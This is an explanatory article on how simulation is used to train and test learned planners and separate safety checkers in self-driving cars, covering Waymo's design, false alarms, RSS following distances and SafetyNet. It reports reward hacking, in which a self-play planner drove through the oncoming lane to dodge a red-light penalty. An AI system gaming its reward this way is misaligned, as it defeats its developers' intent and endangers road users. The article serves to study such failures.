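# Using simulation to train safety checkers for self-driving cars with learned planners

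## What the planner, the checker and the simulator each do

A self-driving car has to decide where to go next many times a second. In a growing number of cars, a learned planner makes that decision. A learned planner is a neural network, a program that engineers train on data instead of writing its rules by hand. It turns what the car senses into a trajectory, which is a path for the next few seconds and a speed at each point along it. Learned planners sometimes produce trajectories that their developers did not expect, so some developers add a safety checker, a separate system that accepts or rejects each trajectory before the car follows it. Because dangerous situations are rare on real roads, developers train and test planners and checkers largely in simulation.

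Waymo's robotaxis have both a learned planner and a safety checker. By August 2026, they had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

### One decision in traffic

When a car cuts in from the right-hand lane just ahead of a Waymo car in the middle lane of a freeway, the Waymo car's cameras, lidar and radar all detect the movement. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, while radar tracks speed and keeps working in fog and heavy rain. Encoder networks combine the readings into a description of the scene, and another network, the decoder, predicts what the surrounding road users will do and generates a trajectory. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described these steps in a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint and said that none of the real-time steps needs a remote data centre.

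The whole sequence takes milliseconds, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026). The car has two computing units that normally share the work, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. This backup doesn't help when a working computer's network picks a bad trajectory, so the checker exists to handle that case.

When another vehicle cuts in, the car can reasonably brake, ease off to let the gap open, or change lanes. Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that this ambiguity is built into driving, because the car cannot see everything and other people are unpredictable. They also compare planners that issue steering, throttle and brake commands directly, which lets the car react fast, with planners that produce a trajectory, which is easier for people to inspect and for other software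 to verify. A checker can read where the car should be in three seconds from a trajectory, but can infer little about that position from a command to turn the wheel slightly left.

Suppose the planner proposes to move into the left lane without slowing down, and a motorcycle is coming up fast in that lane. The checker compares the proposed trajectory with the motorcycle's predicted path, finds that the car and the motorcycle would pass within centimetres of each other, and rejects the trajectory. A checker can make this decision using fixed rules, such as a minimum distance, a learned model, or both.

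The fallback is what the car does after the checker rejects a plan. It might brake in its own lane or follow a trajectory from a simpler planner. Regulators use the word for something more drastic. In California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of rules that the state finalised in April, an automated fallback means bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition, after a system failure or when the car leaves its operating domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which it may drive). Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities commission, states that the company designed its system to be able to reach such a condition when it meets circumstances outside its limits, such as widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo tells its riders that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road.

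These provisions apply when the car cannot continue its trip. When the checker rejects a single trajectory during a cut-in, the response should be much briefer, because a car that stops in a freeway lane is itself a hazard.

### The two errors a checker can make

A checker can accept a trajectory that leads to harm, which is a missed danger, or reject a safe one, which is a false alarm.

In the freeway example, a missed danger means hitting the motorcyclist. A wrongly permitted movement can also do serious harm at low speed. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the Cruise car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.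 No check the car ran blocked this second movement.

False alarms can also be dangerous, because they usually make the car brake for nothing, and there is often somebody behind. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated sudden braking in Zoox robotaxis, and its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Zoox conceded in its recall filing that the software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA's recall notice (2025) gives two examples of what could trigger the braking: a motorcyclist approaching rapidly from behind, and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Zoox updated the software on all 258 cars. Neither document identifies the part of the software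 that ordered the braking, so the case shows the harm a false alarm can do, but not whether a separate checker raised it.

Too much caution can also cause traffic jams. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for remote confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the requests piled up and the delayed replies added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have to be moved first to clear the street. The confirmation requests were a separate mechanism from Waymo's onboard checker, but a checker that stopped cars too readily could cause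 the same kind of jam.

False alarms are hard to keep down because the checker runs so often. A hypothetical checker that examined ten trajectories a second would make 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejected one safe trajectory in a million, it would intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Dolgov put Waymo's driverless mileage at more than 4 million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 4 million miles takes 200,000 hours, so the checker would intervene needlessly about 7,200 times a week. If the planner proposed a truly dangerous trajectory once every thousand hours, false alarms would outnumber real ones by 36 to 1, even if the checker caught every dangerous trajectory.

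An engineer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. For example, requiring a gap of two metres instead of one catches more dangerous trajectories but also rejects more safe ones. Only a checker that better distinguishes dangerous trajectories from safe ones can reduce both errors, and engineers need many examples of danger to train or test it.

### Learning to drive from recordings and from trial and error

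Planners learn in two main ways. In imitation learning, engineers show the network recordings of human driving and adjust it until its output resembles what the human did. For the cut-in, the training data would contain thousands of recorded cut-ins, each paired with the driver's response. If most drivers eased off, the network would learn to do the same. *DriveMLP* (2026), a paper on training planners, attributes this method's dominance to its ability to use very large collections of recorded driving. The method's weakness is that the network learns only from what the recordings contain. Recordings contain few near-crashes, and a small steering error can put the car in a position that no recorded driver was in.

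In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error, with a reward signal scoring the result of each action. In a simulated cut-in, it might swerve and hit the motorcycle, for a large penalty, then brake violently, for a smaller one, and after many attempts settle on slowing early and gently. Learning this way in real traffic would be too dangerous, so the method depends on simulation. It also needs a well-chosen reward, because if the reward counted only collisions, a car that never moved would score perfectly. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists the discovery of new strategies among the strengths of reinforcement learning. This also has a drawback for other road users, who have no experience of strategies that no human driver has demonstrated.

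Developers can train the same planner with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Dolgov said that Waymo found imitation alone insufficient, and that reinforcement learning has to follow it as a form of fine-tuning.

### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

Simulation also comes in two basic forms. Open-loop simulation replays a recorded drive. The planner receives the recorded sensor data and proposes a trajectory, and a program scores it, usually by how closely it matches what the human driver did. The planner's choice doesn't affect the recording, so if it decides to brake for the cut-in and the human driver did not, the next recorded image still shows the view from a car that kept its speed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, compares this to stepping into a video replay.

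In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next. When the car brakes, the gap ahead opens, the simulated driver behind has to brake too, and the planner must deal with the resulting scene. A mistake can therefore grow over several seconds, as it would on the road. The hard part is making the simulated drivers react as real people would. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for testing planners, lists unstable or unrealistic reactions as a limitation of the usual closed-loop tests.

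DriveE2E uses a compromise. The car under test moves freely and receives newly generated sensor data, while all the other vehicles follow paths recorded from real traffic. Those paths are realistic, but the other vehicles don't react to the test car. If the test car brakes earlier than the car in the original recording, the vehicle behind may drive through the space it occupies.

Even this partial feedback appears to help in training. *DriveMLP* trained a small, simple network by reinforcement learning in a simulator where the other vehicles replayed recorded paths. The planner handled random disturbances to its actions substantially better than leading planners trained by open-loop imitation, and it needed less data. This is evidence that practice in recovering from errors matters, but it is weaker evidence about cut-ins, where the outcome depends on how the other driver responds.

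### Waymo's Driver, Simulator, Critic and validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the company's overall design. The design centres on the Waymo Foundation Model, a large network trained to understand driving scenes in general. Waymo adapts this model into three specialised "teacher" models: the Driver, which plans the car's movements, the Simulator, which generates closed-loop scenarios, and the Critic, which evaluates driving. The teachers are too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do.

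The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic work together in two cycles. In the first, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning, and the Critic helps supply the rewards and penalties. In the second, the Critic flags poor behaviour in logs from road driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. The revised Driver then goes through the Simulator and Waymo's safety review before it reaches the fleet.

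The safety checker is separate from these cycles. Waymo calls it the onboard validation layer, and in December 2025 said only that it was separate and rigorous and that it verified the trajectories produced by the Driver's generative model. In its August 2026 article, Waymo describes an "AI-based safety system" that checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

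The Critic and the validation layer both evaluate driving, but only the validation layer can intervene as it happens. In the freeway example, the validation layer has a fraction of a second to stop the car from swinging into the motorcycle's path. The Critic may examine the log of the same event later, without that time limit, and can flag jerky braking as well as danger. Its findings affect only future versions of the Driver.

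Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but it is unclear how independent it is. According to the December description, the decoder that generates the Driver's trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals and the encoders have missed the motorcycle, the planner and its checker could both miss it. Waymo has not said whether the layer has its own perception system. There is a similar doubt about the Critic. Waymo says it is there to keep the Driver from "grading its own homework", but both come from the same foundation model.

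Waymo has also not published how it trains the validation layer. The August article lists reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" among its techniques, but does not describe the data, the reward or the simulated scenarios. Waymo has not disclosed which fallback follows a rejection, how often the layer intervenes, or how many interventions are false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how often the layer prevents a crash.

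Waymo has a commercial reason to stress the layer's importance. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* observes that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt also favour a company with its long head start. In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that purely end-to-end systems, in which one network goes from raw sensor data to steering commands, could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Competitors are no more open about their safeguards. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end systems, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in a design diagram, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says its author could find no details of how it works.

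Public records do not fill the gap. Under the rules that California finalised in April 2026, companies no longer file disengagement reports, which recorded when and why the automated system was switched off during testing. They now report cars stranded in traffic and some hard braking. According to the California State Assembly briefing, companies must report braking when a car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or higher. This requirement covers only vehicles with a testing permit, which excludes Waymo's commercial service. The briefing lists the location, the size of the slowdown and the kind of object that triggered it as required details in each report, but not whether the planner or a checker ordered the braking.

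## Why learned planners act in ways people do not predict

In driving, non-human behaviour means a choice that competent drivers would rarely make in the same scene. Such a choice can be safer than the usual one, more dangerous, or harmless but confusing to people nearby.

Very fast braking may be an example of safer behaviour. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the news article *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the car slowed from 17 miles an hour to 6 before the impact, and Waymo claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo's own computer model of a driver produced that figure. Two federal agencies were still investigating the crash when the article appeared.

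*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a planner that, at some red lights, moved into the oncoming lane and drove through the junction from there. The researchers trained it on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on real roads, and also tested it in other simulators.

The same planner also behaved confusingly without crashing. In 63 test scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The planner drove both cars and avoided every collision, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Human drivers on the side road or behind that car would expect it to keep going. In other tests, the planner's car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle. Both braked in time but then stayed stopped. A safety checker that checks only for collisions would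 not reject the planner's behavior in any of these encounters.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

A small steering error can grow when it takes a planner trained by imitation into situations that are rare in its recordings. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the planner points it half a degree too far to the left. The car is 13 centimetres off its line after one second and 39 centimetres off after three. The recordings contain few examples of a driver steering back from there, so the planner's next output is less reliable. If that output is also wrong, the car moves into a situation that is even rarer in the recordings.

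A learned planner's own actions can lead it into situations that differ from those it was trained on. This is a form of distribution shift, which papers on imitation learning usually call covariate shift. Open-loop simulation can miss it because the planner's actions don't affect what happens next in the simulation.

If a planner can't recover from its mistakes, the number of wrong decisions can grow much faster than the length of the drive. Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong in familiar states. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it will average 0.1 wrong decisions in a ten-second drive. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, and the average is about 5. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the average for the planner that recovers and nearly quadruples it for the one that doesn't.

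More recordings help because they cover more states. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested an imitation model called SMART on 10,000 nine-second scenes in which the other road users followed recorded paths. SMART caused a collision in 12.5% of the scenes after training on 30 minutes of human driving, 3.3% with 30 hours of data, and 1.6% with 52 days of data. These results are consistent with better coverage of states reducing collisions, but extra data also makes a planner better at ordinary driving, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

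### Cues that accompany good driving without causing it

Recordings show what a driver did, but not why. A planner might receive the car's own speed along with the view ahead, and train on many recordings of cars waiting at red lights. In nearly every frame where the car is stopped, the driver keeps it stopped in the next frame. The planner can therefore match the driver almost perfectly by learning to stay stopped whenever the speed is zero, without using the traffic light. It would score well in open-loop simulation, but on the road it might stay stopped when the light turns green.

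In this example, the driver waits because of the red light, and the zero speed only accompanies the waiting. Engineers can look for such mistakes by removing a cue and checking whether the planner's choice changes. Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines in their 63 junction scenes. The planner's yielding changed in only one scene, so they had no evidence that it was using the lines.

In the simulator CARLA, their planner stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching. It had never received a reward for stopping at the lines. It learned by trial and error, so it hadn't picked up a misleading cue from human drivers. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations and found that in 62% of them, the planner had nobody to yield to. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A tester who tried it only at busy junctions might easily conclude that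 it usually obeyed the sign.

### Adding a reward to imitation

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers tried to reduce both problems by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. They trained a planner in closed-loop simulation, using more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving cut into ten-second segments. The planner was rewarded for resembling the recorded driver and penalised for hitting things or leaving the road. The penalties began before contact, by default at a distance of one metre. Imitation could guide the planner where recordings were plentiful, and in unfamiliar states the planner still learned from the penalties what to avoid.

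To find hard scenes, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which segments would lead one of Waymo's planners into a collision or near miss. They then compared four ways of training, counting a failure whenever the car collided or left the road. These are the results for planners trained on the hardest tenth of the data:

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
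|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The hardest scenes are rare, and recordings help least with them. In these scenes, the combined method cut failures by over 38% compared with closed-loop imitation. Across all scenes, it had no advantage over closed-loop imitation and covered less of the route. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better recovery and how much from ignoring misleading cues.

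The combined planner also failed in different ways. The researchers examined 40 failures of the closed-loop imitation planner and 40 of the combined planner. The imitation planner had 16 small side collisions and 8 departures from the road, while the combined planner had 8 and 2. But the combined planner had 7 collisions after straying into another lane or merging badly, and the imitation planner had none. Another 15 of the combined planner's failures happened because it left the recorded driver's path and was hit by a replayed vehicle that could not react. Some of those may be due more to the simulator than to the planner.

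The planner trained with reinforcement learning alone drove the least like a human of the four. It swerved more and accelerated more abruptly because its reward did not penalize either behavior.

### Rewards that a planner satisfies in an unintended way

A planner may achieve the outcome its reward describes in a way its developers never considered. This is easy to see in self-play, because the planner can learn without any human examples. The simulated road users are all copies of the same network, and they learn from one another's driving.

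*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest demonstration, in which Apple researchers built a simulator called Gigaflow that ran up to 150 road users in each of thousands of simulated worlds. One network of six million parameters controlled all of them, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each received rewards for reaching its destination and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, harsh movements, and running red lights or stop signs. The researchers varied the weight of these rewards between road users, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against traffic. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days and used no recordings of human driving.

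The resulting planner beat the best specialised planners on three standard benchmarks. In one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes based on recorded traffic, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the planner's fault. In long simulated drives, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, the researchers cite an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, but the simulated roads were very different from real ones. Every other road user in the long drives was a copy of the same planner, set to put safety first. The planner also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as data, rather than having to infer them from cameras or lidar. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to planners that learn from images.

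Some of Gigaflow's solutions were unusual. When a tailgater accelerated towards it, the planner briefly moved into the oncoming lane to escape. That could prevent a rear-end crash if the road ahead is clear, but it would probably alarm an oncoming driver or a passenger.

Copies of one network can also learn shared habits that work only among themselves. If every car in the simulation gives way to traffic from a side road, nobody crashes, and the reward does not favour the human convention. Cornelisse and colleagues call such habits "alien" and note similar mismatches in cooperative games such as Hanabi. They add that a planner rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. *SPACeR* (2025), another self-play paper, lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

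The red-light manoeuvre in Tartu shows how a planner can exploit a gap in the reward. The researchers had represented each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing the line on red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the planner got through the junction without a penalty by driving round it. Researchers call this reward hacking. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected were of this kind. Most of the rest arose because the test simulator defined running a red light differently from the training simulator.

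Penalising any entry into the junction on red would close this gap, but some behaviour is harder to specify in a reward. The team could not find a general way to compute whether a car had properly yielded at a stop line. They also could not explain why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, even though its developers seemed to have set up the lights and penalties much as the team had. Developers therefore can't be sure that a planner will exploit a gap they find in its reward, and it may exploit others they have missed.

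A small amount of human driving can make self-play planners easier to live with. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a network by imitation on 30 minutes of recordings and froze it. They then trained a new planner by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. During this training, the planner minimised

L = L_RL + λ · D_KL(τ ‖ π)

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, τ is the frozen network, and π is the planner. D_KL measures how far the planner's probabilities for each action differ from the frozen network's, and λ sets how much that difference matters. A planner can still depart from human habits, but it needs a large enough gain in reward to make up for the penalty.

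In replayed human traffic, the planner trained this way caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone. In one example, the planner trained only by self-play squeezes through a narrow gap, while the new planner waits for the others to pass. The new planner left the road more often, however, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%. Because the replayed drivers could not react, the test measures how well the planner fits around human paths, but not whether people would understand what it was about to do.

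### How an update led Waymo's cars to pass school buses

A planner can also start behaving strangely when developers change another part of the software. This happened in 2025, when Waymo's cars began to stop or slow down for school buses showing their stop signals, then drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Texas law, like that of other states, requires drivers to stop for these buses and stay stopped.

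NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when the car stopped for a school bus, the new prediction method could cause the software to treat the car as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature would then favour moving out of the way, and the car would drive past the bus.

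Both parts had a sensible purpose. Better predictions should make driving safer, and a car should move if a bus needs the space. The feature had caused no such problem before the August release, so testing either part alone could easily have missed the fault. Waymo responded by making staying still for a school bus a higher priority than clearing the way.

The report does not specify which of these parts were neural networks, so the recall is good evidence that an update can change a car's behaviour unexpectedly, but weaker evidence about learned planners. Such a conflict between goals could be harder to trace in a learned planner, because there may not be a line of code that sets which goal comes first.

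The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo learned of this through its review of how the cars behave on the road. The police issued no citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, the company decided to issue a formal recall.

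By then, Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November. No collisions had occurred, which is reassuring about the cars' ability to avoid pedestrians. But a collision check would not have been enough, because a trajectory past a stopped bus hits nothing if no child is in the road. A safety checker needs a rule about school buses to reject that trajectory.

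Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so a car in an incident earlier that month could still have had the old software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, saying that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did.

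At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus, so passing a stopped bus is not unusual in itself. The behaviour in the recall was stranger, because the cars stopped for the bus and then left to avoid being in its way.

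In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

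### Comparing a planner with a simulated human driver

Engineers need to know what a competent person would have done before they can call a choice non-human. They can't learn that about a single manoeuvre from crash statistics. In Waymo's analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but a good average can include some very odd decisions. Recordings help only when a human has driven through nearly the same scene. Engineers can put a simulated human driver in any scene they can build, as many times as they like.

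In June 2026, Waymo introduced such a model, called ReD, short for Reference Driver. It developed the model with researchers at the Delft University of Technology and released the research code for non-commercial use. ReD rests on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that explains behaviour as an effort to keep surprise low. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the underlying model works:

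- It judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast its image grows. Small changes in speed are invisible to it at long range.
- It imagines many paths that the other vehicle could take, favouring those that follow the rules of the road.
- It compares these futures with its current plan. If they look bad, surprise builds up, and when the surprise reaches a threshold, the model makes a new plan.
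- It considers only a limited number of plans, weighing the risk of a crash against harsh braking, lost speed and leaving the lane. It also needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

In one simulation, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The model took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking and another 0.6 seconds to select a new plan. With the pedal delay, its car began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

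The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third, in which a car turns right at a junction without giving way. Its typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a Canadian driving simulator. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane at a medium angle, the model collided in 82% of runs, and most human participants also collided.

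Reacting faster can help a driver model in one scene and hurt it in another. In one experiment, researchers removed the gradual build-up of surprise, so that the model replanned at every step. At the junction, it avoided every collision. But when an oncoming car drifted slightly into its lane, it braked early, stopped in the other car's path, and had no way to move aside. It usually crashed in that scene, while the normal version and most human drivers steered out of the way.

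Engineers can put a planner and ReD in the same scene and compare whether each crashes, and how hard. Waymo's older model focused on when a driver would react to a threat. ReD can also simulate the driving before the threat appears. This matters in a case like Santa Monica, because a careful driver passing a school might have been travelling below 17 miles an hour before the child appeared, and a model that starts with the emergency can't account for that.

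The comparison is limited because the published model assumes that other vehicles will not react to what it does, and the researchers tested it against only one vehicle at a time. It does not represent fog, darkness or glare, and the researchers have not tested its assumptions about traffic rules and habits outside English-speaking countries. The published model may also be too low a standard. Waymo describes ReD as a careful and competent driver, but the researchers fitted the published model to ordinary participants. Most of them crashed in one of the scenes, so a planner could match them there and still crash most of the time.

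A better crash result also does not show that other people can anticipate the car. In the school-bus cases, no collision was developing, so a comparison based on avoiding collisions would have revealed little wrong.

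## Checkers built on fixed rules and physics

A safety checker can use tests written by engineers rather than learned from data. Such a checker predicts where other road users could be at each moment along the planner's trajectory, then usually tests whether the car would hit something, whether its tyres, brakes and steering could follow the path, and whether the path breaks a traffic law. If the trajectory fails, the checker replaces it with a fallback.

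The simplest test uses physics to check whether the tyres can hold the car on its planned trajectory. The sideways acceleration of a car in a bend is its speed squared divided by the radius of the bend. At 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles an hour, a bend with a radius of 50 metres requires 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on dry tarmac. A checker can reject that trajectory without any information about why the planner proposed it.

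The collision test is harder because it depends on what other people do. Suppose the motorcycle in the freeway example is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3. After one second, it could be anywhere on a 5.5-metre stretch of road, and after three seconds, anywhere on a 48.5-metre stretch. A checker that kept the car clear of the whole stretch would rarely permit a lane change in traffic.

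Checkers assume that other people behave reasonably. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a method that calculates the areas other road users could reach, but leaves out behaviour that would make them solely responsible for a crash. The method therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds, and somebody may still drive into it.

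### A safe following distance

The best-known set of such assumptions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the legal duty to take reasonable care. They note that a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy highway cannot rule out a crash, so they require only that it never cause one. They then express five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

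For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the minimum safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

where:

- d_min is the gap from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car, with any negative result counted as zero
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
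- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_r is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards
- b_f is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in the meantime, and then brakes at 4. The front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it starts to brake and another 57.8 metres before it stops, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 43 metres, or 2.2 seconds at 20 metres per second.

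If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within its response time. It must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is too short. This is enough to prevent a rear-end collision, because when the gap stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the rear car to respond and stop. The same argument applies each time this happens. The checker can also calculate a limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest one, which keeps the amount of computation small.

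*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) put the following-distance rules through KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, and proved that they prevent collisions. Its method also carries the proof over to executable code. No comparable proof exists for a typical learned planner. But the proof holds only if the assumptions do, and the required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking:

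| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 35 m | 16 m |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 24 m |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 29 m |
| No limit (the front car stops instantly) | 68 m | 49 m |

The rear car cannot measure how hard the front car is able to brake, so its safe following distance depends on an assumed maximum. If that maximum is 6 metres per second squared and the front car brakes at 8, the guarantee fails. If the rear car sets no maximum, it must treat every moving car ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these limits, because the limits determine what one driver may assume about another.

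### SafetyNet, an early test with a learned planner

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) at Toyota's Woven Planet division added a rule-based checker to a planner trained by imitation on 300 hours of human driving. They drove a car with the combined system through San Francisco. The checker rejected trajectories that the car could not physically follow or that ran a red light or stop sign, ignored right of way, or left the road. It also rejected trajectories that overlapped with, or came too close to, another road user's predicted position.

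After rejecting the planner's trajectory, the system generated simple alternatives that followed the lane and held a speed, kept a distance from the vehicle ahead or made an emergency stop. It discarded those that failed the same tests and chose the remaining one closest to the original.

The researchers replayed 80 hours of other recordings in simulation, where other road users could slow down to avoid the car but not steer. The checker reduced collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. It also reduced sharp braking by 92% and close calls by 40%. However, there were 29.5% more cases in which the car drove much more slowly than the human driver had and fell behind.

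With the checker, the car still collided once every 217 miles, although the researchers counted passing within 5 centimetres of a road edge as a collision. They built the simulated scenes from the recorded output of the car's own perception system. A pedestrian missed by that system would also be missing from the simulation, and the car could drive through the spot without registering a collision. The 95% figure therefore measures how well the checker corrects bad planning when the perception system is accurate.

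In some of the trajectories the checker rejected, the planner cut corners or came too close to buses, apparently because it treated all vehicles as about the same size. The checker did not need information about these flaws to reject the trajectories. With the checker, the collision rate stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which were unstable without it.

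On more than 150 miles of public roads, with safety drivers on board, the fallback controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time, or nearly five minutes in every hour. The checker therefore intervened routinely, but the researchers don't report how many of these interventions were false alarms.

### NVIDIA's parallel stack

NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, now sells a more elaborate version of this arrangement. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end network in its DRIVE AV software does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. "Classical" means that engineers divided the work into separate modules and wrote explicit rules for them. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows a modular stack with its own perception, prediction and planning alongside the end-to-end model. Safety guardrails then produce either a validated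 version of the end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

The second perception module makes it less likely that the planner and its checker will both miss the same motorcycle. The benefit is smaller if they use the same sensors, because glare or dirt could then cause errors in both.

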